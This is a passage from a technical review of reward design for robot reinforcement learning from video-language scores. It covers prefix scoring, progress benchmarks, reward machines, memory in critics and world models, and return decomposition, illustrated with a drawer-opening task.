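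Rewound videos help by supplying the missing drops. Without them, the correlation between ReWiND's ranking of attempts and the correct ranking fell from 0.82 to 0.56. But the method assumes that playing a task backwards undoes it, which is wrong for "open the drawer, then close it". Suppose the program plays the successful run up to step 60, when the drawer is open, and then rewinds to step 20, when it was still shut. The video shows the drawer opening and then shutting, as the instruction asks, but its target falls from 0.47 to 0.16 during the rewind. The real closing has a target near 0.8. Training on both would teach the model to give very different scores to nearly the same events.

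Prohibitions cause a different problem. The instruction "don't touch the vase" is already satisfied in the first frame, so a correct score starts at 1 and drops to 0 if the arm touches the vase. Difference rewards then add up to 0 for an agent that avoids the vase and −1 for one that touches it, which is a good training signal. But models trained on $t/T$ have learned to score every episode as starting at 0 and rising to 1.

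Most real prohibitions come with a task, as in "open the drawer without touching the vase". The score should rise as the drawer opens, but touching the vase should lower it permanently, even if no later frame shows contact. A model doesn't learn this from rewound videos, because their scores fall only when the scene looks less advanced. Here the scene may look finished, with the touch visible only in earlier frames.

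Liang and colleagues tested their scorers on videos that separated ordinary progress from cases where a movement lacked its intended effect, the robot broke a constraint, or it achieved a condition and later lost it. The scores given during an episode tracked how far the execution had advanced more closely than what the robot had accomplished. In other videos, the camera didn't show the decisive part of the scene, and none of the scorers signalled that the evidence was missing.

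### Partial clips, changing speed and growing cost

Prefix scoring also means that the video model receives partial episodes. RoboCLIP's encoder learned from captioned clips of activities and normally scores complete episodes. Early in an episode, it would have to compare a video of an arm moving towards a drawer with a sentence about opening and closing it, and its training didn't establish how similar those should be. In ReWiND's tests on successful videos of new tasks, RoboCLIP's score had a rank correlation of −0.01 with time, compared with 0.62 for Video-Language Critic. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Video-Language Critic had trained on videos from the same simulator. But it does show that a score that is usable for finished episodes doesn't necessarily track progress when the video stops early.

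Many models also need a fixed number of frames. Robometer takes eight, always including the first and the current one, and spaces the others evenly. The frames are 2 steps apart at step 14 and 18 apart at step 126, so an arm moving at constant speed appears to move nine times as fast at step 126 as at step 14.

The sampled frames change as the episode grows, so the score can change even if the scene doesn't. Suppose the gripper slips between steps 52 and 56. At step 119, the sampled frames include steps 51 and 68 but nothing in between. At step 126, they include step 54, and the slip becomes visible for the first time. If the score drops, a difference reward penalizes the agent's latest action for a slip that happened 70 steps earlier.

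*Robometer* samples each video to a fixed length so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality. The paper acknowledges that this sampling limits the model's ability to retain information about specific events in very long tasks. Passing every frame avoids that problem but lets the model use length again.

Some scoring methods also rely on frames that don't exist yet. To draw progress curves, Chen and colleagues rescale TOPReward's scores so that the lowest in each episode becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

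$$s_t = \frac{F_t - \min_j F_j}{\max_j F_j - \min_j F_j}$$

Rescaling an episode's scores to run from 0 to 1 requires their minimum and maximum, which aren't known until the episode ends. Rescaling also removes the difference between success and failure. If the log-probability rises from −6 to −4 in a failed episode and from −6 to −0.5 in a successful one, both rescaled curves run from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues use the rescaled values only for evaluation and display, and recommend the raw score for comparing episodes.

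Finally, there is the cost. A program that scores every prefix from scratch processes one frame at the first step, two at the second and so on, for a total of

$$1 + 2 + \dots + T = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

Scoring the episode so far after every frame of a 128-frame episode means processing 8,256 frames in total, about 64 times as many as scoring the whole episode once. Doubling the episode length roughly quadruples the total.

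Several methods can reduce this. Robometer's eight frames per query bring the total down to about 1,000. ReWiND's image encoder doesn't change during training, so a program can encode each frame once, store the result and rerun only the small transformer. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) queries its model only every few steps and repeats the same reward until the next query. That model judges the current frame, sometimes alongside the first one, but the same schedule would work for prefixes.

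With difference rewards, however, the designer should reward each change in score once, at the query, and give zero reward at the steps in between. Repeating the reward for ten steps would multiply it by ten. If the last query falls on the last step, the rewards still sum to the whole-episode score minus $F_0$. Their timing is less precise, because the reward for an action may arrive several steps later.

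### Testing scores on errors and recovery

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark that includes the kind of recording VOC leaves out. It contains 3,156 episodes in which a real two-armed robot either handles parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. In 263 of them, the robot makes a mistake, such as closing its grip on nothing or dropping an object, and then recovers. People marked the stages of each task and the frames in which errors occurred.

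The researchers turned these marks into target scores. Progress rises evenly through each stage, falls during an error, and then rises at whatever rate reaches the stage's final value by its last frame. Suppose a stage lasts 100 frames and takes progress from 0.25 to 0.50, with an error from frame 40 to frame 60. Progress reaches 0.35 before the error, falls to 0.30 during it, and then rises by 0.005 per frame, twice the original rate. The size of the fall depends on how long the error lasts, not on how much work it undoes. A robot that instantly drops a bottle it has spent a long time picking up may lose very little progress.

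Their own model, REMORA, keeps a small memory for each camera and updates it with every new frame instead of reprocessing the prefix, so the computation per step doesn't grow. It predicts a probability for each of 201 progress values. If the images fit two stages equally well, an average would fall between them, so REMORA picks the peak closest to its previous estimate.

On the bottle task, this choice gave an average error of 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.060 when the model took the median of its prediction at each frame. SARM, an earlier model that also uses stages, had an average error of 0.035 after training on the same targets. SARM ordered the frames slightly better, with a rank correlation with the targets of 0.978 compared with REMORA's 0.959, but REMORA's curves were much smoother.

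For parcels, Wang and colleagues also compared the memory with fixed sets of four moments. The average error was 0.0149 with moments from the last 3 frames, 0.0114 with moments from the last 90 frames (three seconds), and 0.0110 with the memory. More history helped, but most of the improvement came from extending the fixed sets from 3 frames to 90.

These averages are a weaker measure of how well models detect errors than the benchmark's name implies. Only one of the 196 parcel episodes in the test set contains a mistake. The bottle test set has 25 such episodes out of 120, but error frames make up only about 3% of the annotated bottle frames in the full dataset. A model could miss every setback and still have a low average error. All the episodes also end in success, and the researchers didn't train an agent with the scores.

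*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests failure more directly, with 2,792 recordings of 35 two-armed tasks. After the same kind of mistake, the robot either carries on, corrects the error, or tries to correct it and fails. A scorer has to tell the last two apart by their result, since the robot attempts a correction in both. Even models that estimated progress well had trouble recognizing effective recoveries, and models with strong results on forward progress and memory could still respond poorly when a task went backwards. In some cases the score kept rising while the video played in reverse, or rebounded after a failed correction. A difference reward would turn that rebound into a positive reward for the failed attempt.

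## Can the whole-episode goal be kept by adding memory or spreading the score?

Window and prefix scoring change what the video model receives. A designer can instead keep the whole-episode goal and help the agent learn it by giving the agent a record of the relevant past, dividing the final score among the steps, or both.

### One extra bit

The simplest record is a single bit, $b_t$, which is 1 if the drawer has been open at any step up to $t$ and 0 otherwise. This bit makes the drawer reward Markovian, and a program can update it from its previous value and the current frame. Without the bit, the critic had to predict 0.5 for both histories at step 110. With it, the critic receives different inputs for the two histories and can predict 1 for one and 0 for the other. Bootstrapping can then carry the correct values back to the pull at step 40.

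The policy also benefits from $b_t$, because it can pull while $b_t = 0$, push when the drawer is open, and stay still when the drawer is shut and $b_t = 1$. If the gripper keeps slipping until step 80, this policy keeps pulling, while one that relies on the step number stops.

### Reward machines

A *reward machine* extends this idea to longer tasks. It is a finite automaton with a set of states $U$, a starting state $u_0$ and a list of propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about the scene such as "the drawer is open". A *labelling function* $L$ determines which propositions hold. At each step, the machine moves to a new state and pays a reward that depends on the move:

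$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, L(s_t)), \qquad r_t = \delta_r(u_t, u_{t+1})$$

The drawer task needs three machine states. The episode ends when the machine reaches "done".

| Machine state | If the drawer is open | If the drawer is shut |
|---|---|---|
| Not opened yet | Move to "opened", reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
| Opened | Stay, reward 0 | Move to "done", reward 1 |

This machine gives the reward at step 100, when the drawer shuts, instead of at step 128. A designer could also give part of the reward when the drawer opens. For "open the drawer without touching the vase", the machine would enter a rejecting state as soon as the arm touched the vase, ending the episode with no further reward. A prefix scorer can fail to account for such a contact if later frames don't show it, but the machine can't leave its rejecting state.

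The agent receives the pair $(s, u)$ as its state. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, write the dynamics of these pairs as

$$P(s', u' \mid s, u, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[u' = \delta_u(u, L(s'))\big]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the machine would move to $u'$ and 0 otherwise. Both the dynamics and the rewards are then Markovian, so standard algorithms apply. The cost is small, because 1,000 environment states and three machine states give at most 3,000 pairs.

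Usually, a person has to write both the automaton and the labelling function. Shehab and colleagues infer them from an expert's behaviour, without access to rewards or labels. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. A drawer expert, for example, pulls at step 0 and rests at step 110. A constraint solver searches for labels and transitions consistent with every such pair of histories. If the environment has $|S|$ states and the machine at most $u_{\max}$, histories of up to $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps provide all the constraints needed, which is 1,024 steps for a grid of 64 cells and four machine states. The researchers demonstrated the method in grid worlds. It requires an expert that can already do the task and a finite set of states, which camera images rarely provide.

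### Building the machine from a sentence

RM-VLM uses a pretrained language model to turn the instruction into propositions and an automaton, and a pretrained vision-language model to check the propositions in each image. Parac and colleagues used Gemma-4-31B for both. The vision-language model only has to answer questions such as "Is the drawer open?", while the automaton keeps track of the order of events.

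One wrong answer can put the automaton in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. RM-VLM therefore keeps a *belief*, a probability for each machine state. If $\tilde L$ is the set of labels the model reports and $L$ a possible set of true labels, the update is

$$\tilde u_t[u'] \;\propto\; \sum_u \tilde u_{t-1}[u] \sum_{L:\ \delta_u(u,L)=u'} P(L \mid u)\,P(\tilde L \mid L)$$

The term $P(\tilde L \mid L)$ reflects how often the vision-language model is wrong about each proposition, and $P(L \mid u)$ expresses what is physically plausible in machine state $u$. In one example, an agent has to reach a red object in a world where every object has both a colour and a shape. If the model outputs "red" but no shape, the output is probably a mistake, and the belief that the agent hasn't reached the object stays at about 94%. If the model outputs "red" and "circle", the belief that the agent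 has reached the object rises to about 84%.

The agent receives the belief along with the image, and its main reward is the change in the expected total reward the machine has given so far. Parac and colleagues trained agents on fixed datasets in three simulated domains. GeoGrid is an 8-by-8 grid of coloured shapes, OGBench-Scene has a robot arm with a drawer, a window and locks, and MiniWorld-Pickup is a first-person 3D room. Two of the baselines used the same vision-language model without an automaton. One estimated progress with GVL, which scores shuffled frames, and the other judged whether the whole task was complete. The table gives success rates, averaged over five runs.

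| Task | GVL | Success detection | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: red, green, then blue triangle | 31% | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| OGBench: open drawer and window | 63% | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| OGBench: close both, then lock both | 10% | 9% | 53% | 97% |
| OGBench: put cube in drawer | 6% | 2% | 87% | 86% |
| MiniWorld: red, green, then blue box | 21% | 20% | 74% | 75% |

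In GeoGrid and MiniWorld, the GVL and success-detection agents had recurrent policies, so they could have learned to remember which objects they had visited. Their poor results suggest that memory in the policy isn't enough if the reward doesn't track the sequence.

Another test isolated the reward model's memory. Parac and colleagues measured the rank correlation between estimated progress and time (VOC) over 200 optimal runs of "reach a triangle, then a circle". GVL scored 0.54, because its shuffled frames don't show whether the agent has already reached the triangle. The score rose to 0.88 when visited objects turned yellow. It was 0.99 when the vision-language model found the moment the agent reached the triangle and GVL scored the parts before and after it separately. All the runs were successful, so the test doesn't show whether the model recognizes failure.

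### When the labels are wrong

The weak result for closing and locking comes mainly from the labels. The model was right in 74.6% of frames about whether the drawer was open, but in only 59.0% about whether the window was fully open. The window was fully open in 36.1% of frames, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate, at 63.9%.

Yet with the same labels, agents opened the drawer and window 98% of the time. The automaton for that task includes the fact that a locked window can't open, and the model recognized locks almost perfectly. Success fell to 59% when the researchers left such facts out and treated every label as correct. It was no better, at 49%, when they left the facts out but used a belief that allowed for labelling errors. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowledge about the scene.

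The learning algorithm also matters. With the same imperfect reward, a different offline algorithm raised success at closing and locking from 53% to 92% but did worse on the two cube tasks.

These experiments don't test the full process from sentence to trained agent, because policy training used propositions, automata and plausibility rules written by experts. The language model's automata, evaluated separately, were equivalent to the experts' in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six were malformed. Estimating the labelling error rates also required some correctly labelled episodes. As with RoboCLIP, the researchers used true success rates to choose which version of each agent to report, though they then measured that version on new episodes.

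Parac and colleagues list counting among the things a reward machine can't express, though a machine can count to a fixed number, as in "open the drawer three times", by using one state for each count. "Open the drawer as often as the light flashes" would need infinitely many states because the count has no upper limit. A larger limitation for video rewards is that the machine replaces the video score with a list of events. This keeps the goal of opening and then closing the drawer, but loses a demonstrator's smooth movement unless someone can express smoothness as a proposition.

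### Letting a network learn what to remember

A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, the *hidden state*, from step to step and updates it with each observation. Training determines what the vector retains, so the network doesn't require a list of events. A recurrent critic can distinguish the two histories at step 110, and a recurrent policy can choose different actions after them. The critic's memory matters more for "open the drawer, then close it", but "leave the drawer as you found it" requires memory in the policy too.

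The critic is used only in training, so a designer can give it information that the robot won't have later, such as the state of a reward machine, which the simulator computes. The policy's memory has to work from the robot's own observations.

Whether a network learns to retain the right information depends on the reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) compares five recurrent designs and a memoryless network, all trained with PPO. In one task, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent has to remember which steps were safe. The paper compares a reward for reaching the goal with two denser versions. One also rewarded progress along the path, and the other also gave a tiny reward for re-entering tiles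 the agent already knew. The table gives success rates over ten runs.

| Network | Goal only | Progress along the path | Re-entering known tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 31% | 3% |
| LSTM | 14% | 26% | 6% |
| RetNet | 16% | 75% | 7% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 67% | 2% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 44% | 2% |
| No memory | 6% | 5% | 1% |

Both denser rewards arrived about equally often, but only the reward for progress helped. That reward reinforces using exactly the information the agent has to remember. So density alone is not a good basis for judging a replacement for the whole-episode score.

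A different task required the agent to look at an object near the start and choose the matching branch at a distant junction. With a narrow field of view, the GRU, LSTM and RetNet agents did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar places raised their success to between 91% and 98%. These networks could easily retain one fact for that long, but without the bonus they hadn't learned to go and look at the object. The drawer task also depends on one fact, and a larger memory wouldn't help an agent that never opens the drawer, because it would have nothing to remember.

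No design was best everywhere. RetNet did well on the invisible path with the progress reward, but it never correctly repeated ten symbols in reverse order, while GRU and LSTM did so about 90% of the time. Each comparison changed the whole agent's memory, so the results don't separate the effect of the policy's memory from that of the critic's.

### Memory in a learned world model

Some agents train inside a *world model*, a network that predicts how observations will change in response to actions. This lets them learn from imagined sequences, or *rollouts*, without moving a robot. A whole-episode video reward is hard to apply to these rollouts because they consist of internal vectors, not video frames, and usually cover only part of an episode.

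Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024), in *GenRL*, avoid generating a video for the scorer. A video-language encoder that normally takes eight frames turns the instruction into a vector, and another network turns that vector into a sequence of target states in the world model. The reward at each imagined step is the similarity between the predicted state and the matching target,

$$r_t = \cos\!\big(g(s^{\text{imagined}}_{t+1}),\; g(s^{\text{target}}_{t+1})\big)$$

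where $g$ is the first layer of the network that turns states back into images.

An agent lying on the ground can't immediately match the first frame of "running", so the program slides the target sequence along the imagined rollout to find the best match. It compares everything before that point with the first target state. The reward at a step can depend on other parts of the rollout, so it isn't strictly Markovian either.

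On 14 locomotion and kitchen tasks represented in its training data, GenRL averaged 0.80 on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is an expert. One baseline used the world model to predict the encoder's vector for the last eight frames and compared it with the instruction's vector. This baseline scored 0.70. The best agent trained on video similarity without a world model scored 0.41. Short imagined clips can therefore provide a useful reward. The baseline's result also indicates that the world model retains a fair amount of information about those eight frames.

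The drawer task needs a much longer memory. GenRL's state vector $s_t$ encodes a single observation, so identical images before the opening and after the closing produce the same vector. A separate hidden state carries information over time, but it is trained to predict the next state. A shut drawer behaves the same way whether or not it has been open before, so remembering the opening does not improve that prediction. The model also trains on sequences of 48 steps, too short to contain both the opening at step 40 and the closing at step 100. Training the world model to predict the final score or the state of a reward machine as well could help it remember the opening, if the sequences were long enough. Mazzaglia and colleagues leave actions longer than the encoder's eight frames to future work.

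### Learning rewards that add up to the score

Memory makes the reward predictable but doesn't bring it forward. *Return decomposition* deals with the delay by learning a reward for each step such that the rewards add up to the episode's score. The standard version trains a network $\hat r$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The video model has to run only once per episode, to supply $R(\tau)$. The much smaller network then provides a reward at every step, so the video model doesn't have to score every prefix.

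Each training update for this network involves every step of an episode. To reduce the cost, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, draw $K$ steps at random, add up their predicted rewards and multiply by $T/K$. This estimate is right on average but noisy. They prove that training on it is equivalent to minimizing the original loss plus a penalty,

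$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\,T^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t\big[\hat r(s_t,a_t)\big]\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\right]$$

which discourages large differences between the rewards within an episode. With $K = T$ the penalty disappears. With $K = 1$ and episodes of equal length, each action in a given state gets the average score of all the episodes that contain it, divided by $T$. This extreme can reward irrelevant habits that successful agents happen to share. With a larger $K$, the network can attribute the success to other steps in the sample.

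Ren and colleagues tested the method with $K = 64$ on simulated locomotion tasks of up to 1,000 steps, where the agent received the total reward only at the end. It generally learned faster and reached better final results than RUDDER and equal redistribution. It also beat a version without the penalty in most tasks, so the smoothing itself seems to help. But the hidden reward really was a sum in all of these tasks, and they leave nonlinear decompositions to future work.

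### What a sum gets wrong in the drawer task

The drawer score isn't a sum of rewards for states and actions, so return decomposition can only find the closest sum, even if the network also receives the step number. Suppose the agent either opens and shuts the drawer or leaves it alone in each half of the episode, and all four combinations are equally common. The true score is 1 unless the agent leaves the drawer alone both times. The best fit by least squares gives these totals:

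| First half | Second half | True score | Best sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens and shuts | Opens and shuts | 1 | 1.25 |
| Opens and shuts | Leaves it alone | 1 | 0.75 |
| Leaves it alone | Opens and shuts | 1 | 0.75 |
| Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | 0 | 0.25 |

Opening and shutting the drawer in the second half adds 0.5 in both cases, although it should add 1 if the agent hasn't done it before and 0 if it has. An agent trained on this reward would do the task twice. That wastes time here, and would be wrong if the instruction said to do it only once.

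With the bit added, the step rewards can sum exactly to the episode's score. The first opening gets 0, shutting the drawer gets 1, and reopening it gets −1. The total is 1 whenever the drawer has been open and ends up shut, however many times the agent opens and shuts it. Spreading the score over the steps therefore still requires memory when the task depends on history.

### Spreading the score with a network that has memory

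*RUDDER* builds memory into the redistribution itself. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, processes the episode from the start and predicts the final return at each step. The change in this prediction becomes the reward:

$$\tilde r_t = \hat G_t - \hat G_{t-1}, \qquad \hat G_{-1} = 0$$

Suppose the LSTM's prediction starts at 0.3, rises to 0.8 when the drawer opens and reaches 1 when it shuts. The agent receives 0.3 at the first step, 0.5 for opening the drawer and 0.2 for shutting it. If the LSTM has learned that opening and shutting the drawer again changes nothing, doing so earns nothing extra overall.

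This resembles a difference reward based on prefix scores, except that a prefix score measures what the agent has achieved so far, while RUDDER's LSTM predicts how the episode will end. That prediction depends on what the current policy tends to do next, so the LSTM has to keep learning from fresh data as the policy changes. Ren and colleagues cite this requirement and the difficulty of predicting distant returns as weaknesses of RUDDER.

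The best policies stay the same as long as the redistributed rewards in every episode add up to the original return, even if the redistribution is poor. The proof doesn't require the original reward to be Markovian, so it also covers a whole-episode video score. The LSTM's last prediction may be wrong, so a designer has to add the difference between the true score and that prediction to the final reward to keep the total exact.

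A good redistribution also makes learning much easier. In the ideal case, the expected sum of future rewards is zero after every action, because each action has already been credited with its full effect on the expected return. The agent then only has to average immediate rewards instead of predicting distant ones. But this ideal reward is generally not Markovian, even when the original problem is, because it depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. With a history-dependent video score, it may depend on anything the LSTM has retained, so a critic that receives only the current state may still mispredict it.

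If the last frame shows whether the task succeeded, the LSTM can learn to predict the return perfectly from that frame and ignore what caused the outcome, which leaves almost all of the reward at the end. Selvakumar's reimplementation discourages this by also training the LSTM to predict the return at every earlier step.

Other methods assign rewards to stretches of an episode. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes an extension of least-squares decomposition that divides the return among all time intervals. An interval from step 40 to step 100 contains both the opening and the closing, so its reward can depend on their order. This makes the model much more flexible, but a 128-step episode has 8,256 intervals, including the whole episode. A network could fit any score by assigning all of it to that one interval, and the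 agent would again have only a single reward for the whole episode.

### Crediting only the decisions that matter

Selvakumar's own method, visual causal-chain bookmarking, identifies the decisions that affect the outcome and gives them the credit, instead of spreading the return over every step. Despite the name, neither of its experiments uses images or video.

In the first experiment, an agent decides at step 0 whether to repair a watch and learns the profit 50 steps later. A statistical test compares how often each part of the state changes under each action. Only the record of whether the watch was repaired depends on the action, so the program marks that decision as a bookmark. It then averages the complete returns of the episodes that followed each action, leaving random events such as transport delays out of the comparison.

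The test identified the correct structure in all 20 runs. With bookmarking, the agent took an average of 1,532 episodes to reach 95% correct decisions, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. One slow run raised the bookmarking average considerably; the other 19 took between 1,196 and 1,221 episodes. However, this task suits the method unusually well because only one decision matters and the list of state variables is short.

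The second experiment trained a language-model agent to complete tasks by operating apps. The program bookmarked every tool call that changed something and gave more weight to the calls whose output most resembled the final observation. Success rose from 35.4% to 45.8%, but each method had only one training run, so the difference could be due to chance.

The statistical test would be difficult to apply to a robot. Almost every action moves the arm, so the test would probably bookmark almost every step. A designer could restrict the test to changes in the drawer, but a program would then have to recognize from the images when the drawer opens and shuts, which is the same labelling problem that limited RM-VLM.
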